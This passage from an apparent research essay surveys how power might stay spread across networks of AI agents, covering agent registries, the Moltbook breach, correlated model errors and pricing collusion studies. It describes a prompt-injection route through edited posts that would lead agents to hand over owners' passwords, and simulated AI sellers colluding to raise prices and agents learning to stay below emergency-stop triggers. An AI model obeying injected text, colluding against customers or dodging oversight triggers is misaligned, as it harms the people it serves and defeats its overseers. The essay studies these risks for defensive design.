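This seems right for models at the frontier, since the largest training runs over the internet have used about a thousandth of the computing used by the largest runs overall. It is less reassuring about dangerous abilities that are at the frontier now but will take less computing to reproduce later. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Even at 3-fold, a 1,000-fold gap would close in just over six years without internet runs getting any larger. Transformer adds that a shift to reinforcement learning could make training harder for governments to track.

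Buterin accepts that his switch would be a stopgap. He expects anything possible on a supercomputer will probably be possible on a laptop five years later. A pause of one or two years would therefore be worthwhile only if people used it to build defences that would still work after it ended, such as more secure software and faster vaccine development.

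## Networks of AI agents and the services that connect them

Limits on chips mostly assume that the danger will come from one very capable model trained on a lot of hardware. But weaker AI systems that pass work to each other might do things none of them could do alone. Some researchers think advanced AI will arrive this way, and that power could then stay spread out because no single system would hold all of it. Whether it does depends on who runs the services that connect the systems, and on how different the systems really are.

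### Services instead of one mind

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, objected in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) to picturing superintelligence as a single mind with its own goals. In his slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he argued that AI systems come from research and development tasks, and that AI can take over more and more of these tasks, including building new AI. Eventually, he argued, people would be able to get a new AI system for almost any job they want done.

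Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. Together, the services would have general intelligence, because they could produce a service for any task, but each would do only its own job. He accepted that people would also build agents, but said in a talk at EA Global (2018) that in this picture they "are not central, they are products". No single system would need broad power. A translation service doesn't need a bank account, and a service that designs proteins doesn't need to know how to persuade a politician. Someone who captured one service would therefore gain only the ability to do that service's job.

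Critics reply that a unified agent may work better. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that AI that acts on its own will beat AI that only advises, partly because it can choose what data to gather and doesn't have to wait for people. If so, a company that split its AI into narrow systems for safety would lose customers to one that didn't.

Developers have mostly built general models since then, which is a problem for Drexler's picture even if narrow services remain popular. A coding service and a translation service may use the same model with different instructions and tools. Whoever controls that model then has some control over both services.

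### A market of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind describe a "patchwork AGI", in which general intelligence comes from many agents that are each too limited to have it alone. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trend. The researchers expect businesses to divide work this way because the best model costs too much for most tasks.

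Such a group of agents could reach general intelligence without anyone noticing, because there would be no single model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that work together unusually closely.

Their argument relies partly on the weaknesses of single models. They say the longest software tasks most models could complete were under three hours long. At the rate Mozilla measured for closed models, that limit grows about 4.5-fold each year, so a single model needs less help than it did in 2025. But better agents also make groups of agents more capable, and a cheap specialist may still be good enough for most jobs.

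To keep such a market safe, Tomašev and colleagues propose separating it from the open internet with monitored gates, setting minimum standards for every agent, and adding outside regulation. Many of their safeguards need someone to run them:

| Safeguard | How it would work | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each agent registers a cryptographic key, and its owner proves their legal identity | Whoever keeps the central directory and checks the owners |
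| Activity log | Agents record their transactions in a form that nobody can secretly alter | Members could keep it jointly |
| Reputation | Agents that break trust lose their credentials | Whoever can revoke credentials |
| Deposits | An agent puts down money before risky work and loses it if it acts maliciously or carelessly | Software can hold the money, but a judge has to assess the conduct |
| Automatic contracts | Software pays an agent only if its work meets the terms | Software for simple tasks, an AI judge for the rest |
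| Emergency stops | Activity slows or halts when it looks dangerous | Whoever sets the triggers and approves the restart |

Only the log and the simplest contracts could run without an operator. Tomašev and colleagues also want to keep the triggers for emergency stops secret, because agents would otherwise learn to stay just below them. Blockchains usually work without an operator by publishing a rule and letting every member enforce it, which is impossible when the rule is secret.

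They acknowledge this difficulty. Their plan needs some central enforcement, and they warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture it and use the safeguards against others. They want several independent overseers, which would help, but if all of them rely on one directory, whoever keeps it can still exclude an agent from the whole market.

### Directories with many owners

Helping members find each other is one of the jobs that every network has to do, and MIT's NANDA project wants to do it without one central directory. Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DNS*, describe its index as a quilt of many registries. A search goes as follows:

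1. A person or agent looks up another agent's name in the index.
2. The index returns a short signed record, of 120 bytes or less, that gives the location of the agent's details.
3. The searcher downloads the details, which list the agent's abilities and current address, and checks who signed them.
4. The searcher contacts the agent directly.

The two agents don't need the index again until the record expires, which takes an hour in the paper's example, so they could keep working if the index failed briefly. Companies, cloud providers and public bodies could each run a copy of the index, so no single owner could switch it off.

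The signatures are harder to decentralise. According to Raskar and colleagues, an issuer authorised by NANDA's framework, or by an authority for a particular field, must sign an agent's details. Whoever authorises the issuers strongly influences which agents people trust. Users can choose which issuers to accept, or insist on two independent audits, but most will probably keep their software's default settings, as many newcomers to Mastodon do.

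Credentials in this system can last less than five minutes, which makes it easy to cut off a hacked agent. But an issuer can also cut off an honest agent by not renewing its credential, much as Pluralis could cut off machines in its training run. Large companies such as Google or Amazon can keep agents in their own stores, with the index pointing only to the store. The company would then decide which of those agents outsiders could reach.

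Having many registries protects agents from a single hostile owner. But a fraudster removed from one registry can move to another unless the registries share their blacklists, and an agent added to a shared blacklist by mistake is shut out of all of them. The NANDA plan and DeepMind's central directory each avoid one of these problems but have the other.

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares NANDA with four other systems. Raskar and Chari co-wrote the paper, so they are partly judging their own work. The MCP Registry, a central list of tools for agents, requires publishers to sign in through GitHub. With A2A Agent Cards, each owner posts a description of their agent on their own website, which avoids a central list but relies on the internet's domain name system. AGNTCY spreads its listings over many machines but relies on a signing service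 that critics consider partly centralised. Entra Agent ID is a Microsoft product for managing a company's agents.

GitHub also belongs to Microsoft, so Microsoft has some control over admission to two of the five. NANDA's own index supports signing in with a Google account, according to *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025). Someone who relied on this could lose access to their listing if Google closed their account.

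### Moltbook

Moltbook, an early network of AI agents, had a single operator and almost no checks on who joined. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026 as a social network where agents post, comment and vote while people watch. He said AI had built the site from his description and he had written none of the code. Most of the agents used OpenClaw, an assistant that can run on Claude, GPT, Gemini and other models. Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов* reports that one bot moderated the site, deleting spam and banning offenders.

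Three days after the launch, researchers from the security company Wiz took only minutes to find a database key in the code that the site sent to visitors' browsers. The database did not limit what someone with the key could do. With such limits, the exposed key would have been harmless. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* says that anyone could read the credentials of 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some conversations contained passwords for other services, including OpenAI's. A stranger could use an agent's credentials to post as that agent.

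Fortune (2026) gives the same number of credentials, but its figure comes from Wiz. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently, which is stronger confirmation. Moltbook closed the last gap a little under three hours after Wiz reported the problem, and then reset every agent's key, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*.

The first repairs stopped strangers from reading the most sensitive data, but strangers could still edit posts, as Wiz showed by changing one. Editing was the greater danger because an agent can treat text it reads as an instruction from its owner, a weakness known as prompt injection. An attacker could have rewritten a popular post to tell thousands of agents to send over their owners' passwords. Although the agents had different owners and ran on different companies' models, a single database mistake exposed all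 of them.

The number of agents was also misleading. The database listed only 17,000 owners, with an average of about 88 agents each. Gal Nagli, who took part in Wiz's investigation, said he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent, about a third of the total. This Sybil attack was easy because Moltbook didn't limit registrations or check whether an account belonged to an AI. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) later counted about 185,000 active agents.

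Meta now owns Moltbook, which it agreed to buy on 10 March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who praised the founders' approach to "connecting agents through an always-on directory". If agents start doing business with each other, owning the directory they use could be worth far more than owning a forum.

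By October, Meta's network had 2.92 million registered agents and had linked 214,000 of them to a verified human owner, according to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026). Owners verify themselves by confirming an email address and posting a code on X, which gives Elon Musk's company some influence over who can join. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts that Exame sampled from June to September, up from 6% when the site was new. Exame found no evidence that Meta's purchase of the site had caused this concentration. Three accounts posted about every three minutes, although the published limit was one post per half hour, and Exame couldn't tell whether they had permission to exceed it.

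### Agents that make the same mistakes

Even if every agent had a different owner, they might all make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

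Random choice is a weak baseline, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, and people answering independently would choose it too. Better models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which is more worrying. If that trend continues, agents will become less independent as they improve.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would have missed every interview. With the models, about 20% did. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so rejecting them was correct. But an applicant whom one model underrated was more likely to be underrated by the others too.

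Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

A group of k models is worth k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent votes. Adding more equally correlated models would never raise the total above 1/0.391 ≈ 2.56.

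All nine models were wrong on 51 of the questions. If their errors had been independent, less than one such case would have been expected. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model (71.8%). With independent models of the same individual accuracy, it would have been right about 94% of the time. Many of the questions were ambiguous, and Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched what most of 100 people had said. The people's answers weren't fully independent either, but they scored 5.79 on the same measure, so the models were much more alike than the people were.

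*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar test results. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting couldn't identify which one. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show mathematically that shared errors keep a majority vote's error rate above a minimum, however many members vote. Taking shared errors into account also made predictions of committees' losses considerably more accurate in their data, which covered 174,384 votes by 28 models.

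Using models from different companies may not make their answers much more independent. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. Thirty estimates from different models were equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than the rest. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer agreed more often, but only by two to seven percentage points after adjusting for other factors.

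This weakens the safeguards for a market of agents. Tomašev and colleagues say their layers of protection will be robust if the layers mostly fail for different reasons. But an AI judge may have the same blind spots as the agent it judges. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it scored models weaker than itself too highly, because it marked mistakes it shared with them as correct.

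### Collusion between agents

Agents can also work together against other people's interests. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run competing shops and set prices over many rounds. The agents were mostly versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. They were instructed to maximise profit over a short or a long period, but not to cooperate.

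| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-term | About 0% |
| Two long-term | 22% |
| One long-term, one short-term | 10% |
| Two with unequal data on prices | 7% |
| Two long-term, one a larger model | 21% |
| Three long-term | 36% |
| Four long-term | 11% |
| Five long-term | 3% |

Using models of different sizes hardly changed the price, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed. Giving the sellers different goals or different information lowered it much more. Having five sellers also did, though three sellers charged more than two. For pricing at least, agents seem to act independently when their owners want and know different things, and a choice between two versions of a model does much less to make them independent.

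Removing one colluding agent may not end the collusion. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tested pairs of AI sellers in a market where the competitive price was $1.47 and a monopoly would have charged $1.93. Three of the five pairs colluded, which the study defined as both sellers pricing between about $1.70 and $2.32, and the other two pairs charged even more. When the researchers replaced a colluding seller, the new seller's first price was above the monopoly level, so customers were worse off than before.

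In another of the study's markets, all five sellers asked the same price every hour. They continued after the researchers wiped their memories and messages, because they could read past prices in the public trading record. Prices were close to or below the competitive level in four of the five sessions, so the coordination did little harm. But the result suggests that a public activity log, which would help overseers catch collusion, could also help agents collude.

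*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that AI sellers colluded more when they could send each other private messages, and that GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) found that small changes to the instructions owners give an agent can substantially change how far prices rise. All of these studies used simulated markets, so they are better evidence that agents can collude than that they commonly do.

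### When one member is faulty

One faulty agent can also make a whole group fail, and the damage it does depends on which agents communicate with each other. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) compared a group in which a leader coordinated three workers with one in which all four agents exchanged answers with each other. Errors spread less in the group with a leader.

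The same study shows the risk of relying on a leader. A leader can contain a worker's mistake, but the workers can do little about a bad plan. In a group solving mathematics problems, putting errors into the solver's messages reduced accuracy from 28% to 20%. Accuracy fell to 14% when the researchers also corrupted the critic, which checks the work, and to 12% when they corrupted the planner instead of the critic. With another method of making agents faulty, accuracy was 14% with a faulty solver and critic but only 2% with a faulty solver and planner.

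*ResMAS* (2026) tested 30 randomly arranged groups and found that those with more agents and more links generally coped better with faults. It also found that a group with several levels did better than one with a single centre. The benefit of more links seems to contradict the finding that all-to-all discussion spreads errors, but links can carry corrections as well as mistakes, so the result may depend on whether agents check what they receive.

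Damaged messages can stop a group of agents from completing its tasks even when every agent works properly. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), groups arranged as a chain or a hierarchy completed 34.7% to 75.9% of their tasks when faults occurred at one stage of communication, but none when faults occurred at another. An attacker who knew the arrangement would target that second stage, or the planner, so tests with random faults make a group look safer than it is.

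### Counting owners and suppliers

Moltbook had 1.5 million registered agents but 17,000 owners and one database, and a handful of companies supplied most of the models. The number of owners is relevant to the risk of misuse, since any of them could tell their agents to do harm, while the risk of capture or shutdown depends on how many companies supply the models and how many people run the connecting services.

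If a network can reach agreement only when fewer than a third of its members are dishonest, it matters how many companies supply the members' models. Suppose a hundred agents vote on a shared record and run on three companies' models in nearly equal shares. One company's model then runs 34 of the agents, so a single flaw in that model, or a secret loyalty planted in it, could break the agreement. However many agents it has, the network needs at least four equal suppliers to survive one bad one, and seven to survive two. Even four may not be enough if their models share weaknesses, or if one government can give orders to all four companies.

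Agents that run open-weight models on their owners' machines are harder to shut down. But every copy of a model has the same flaws until its owner fixes them, so a prompt injection that works on one copy will probably work on most of the others.

Many agents therefore don't count as many independent actors when a few companies supply their models. They are most independent when their owners have different aims and information and can switch suppliers quickly. A network could reduce its dependence on any one model by letting no model run more than a quarter of its validators. But owners could lie about which model they use, so somebody would have to check, and whoever did could also decide whose agents to turn away.
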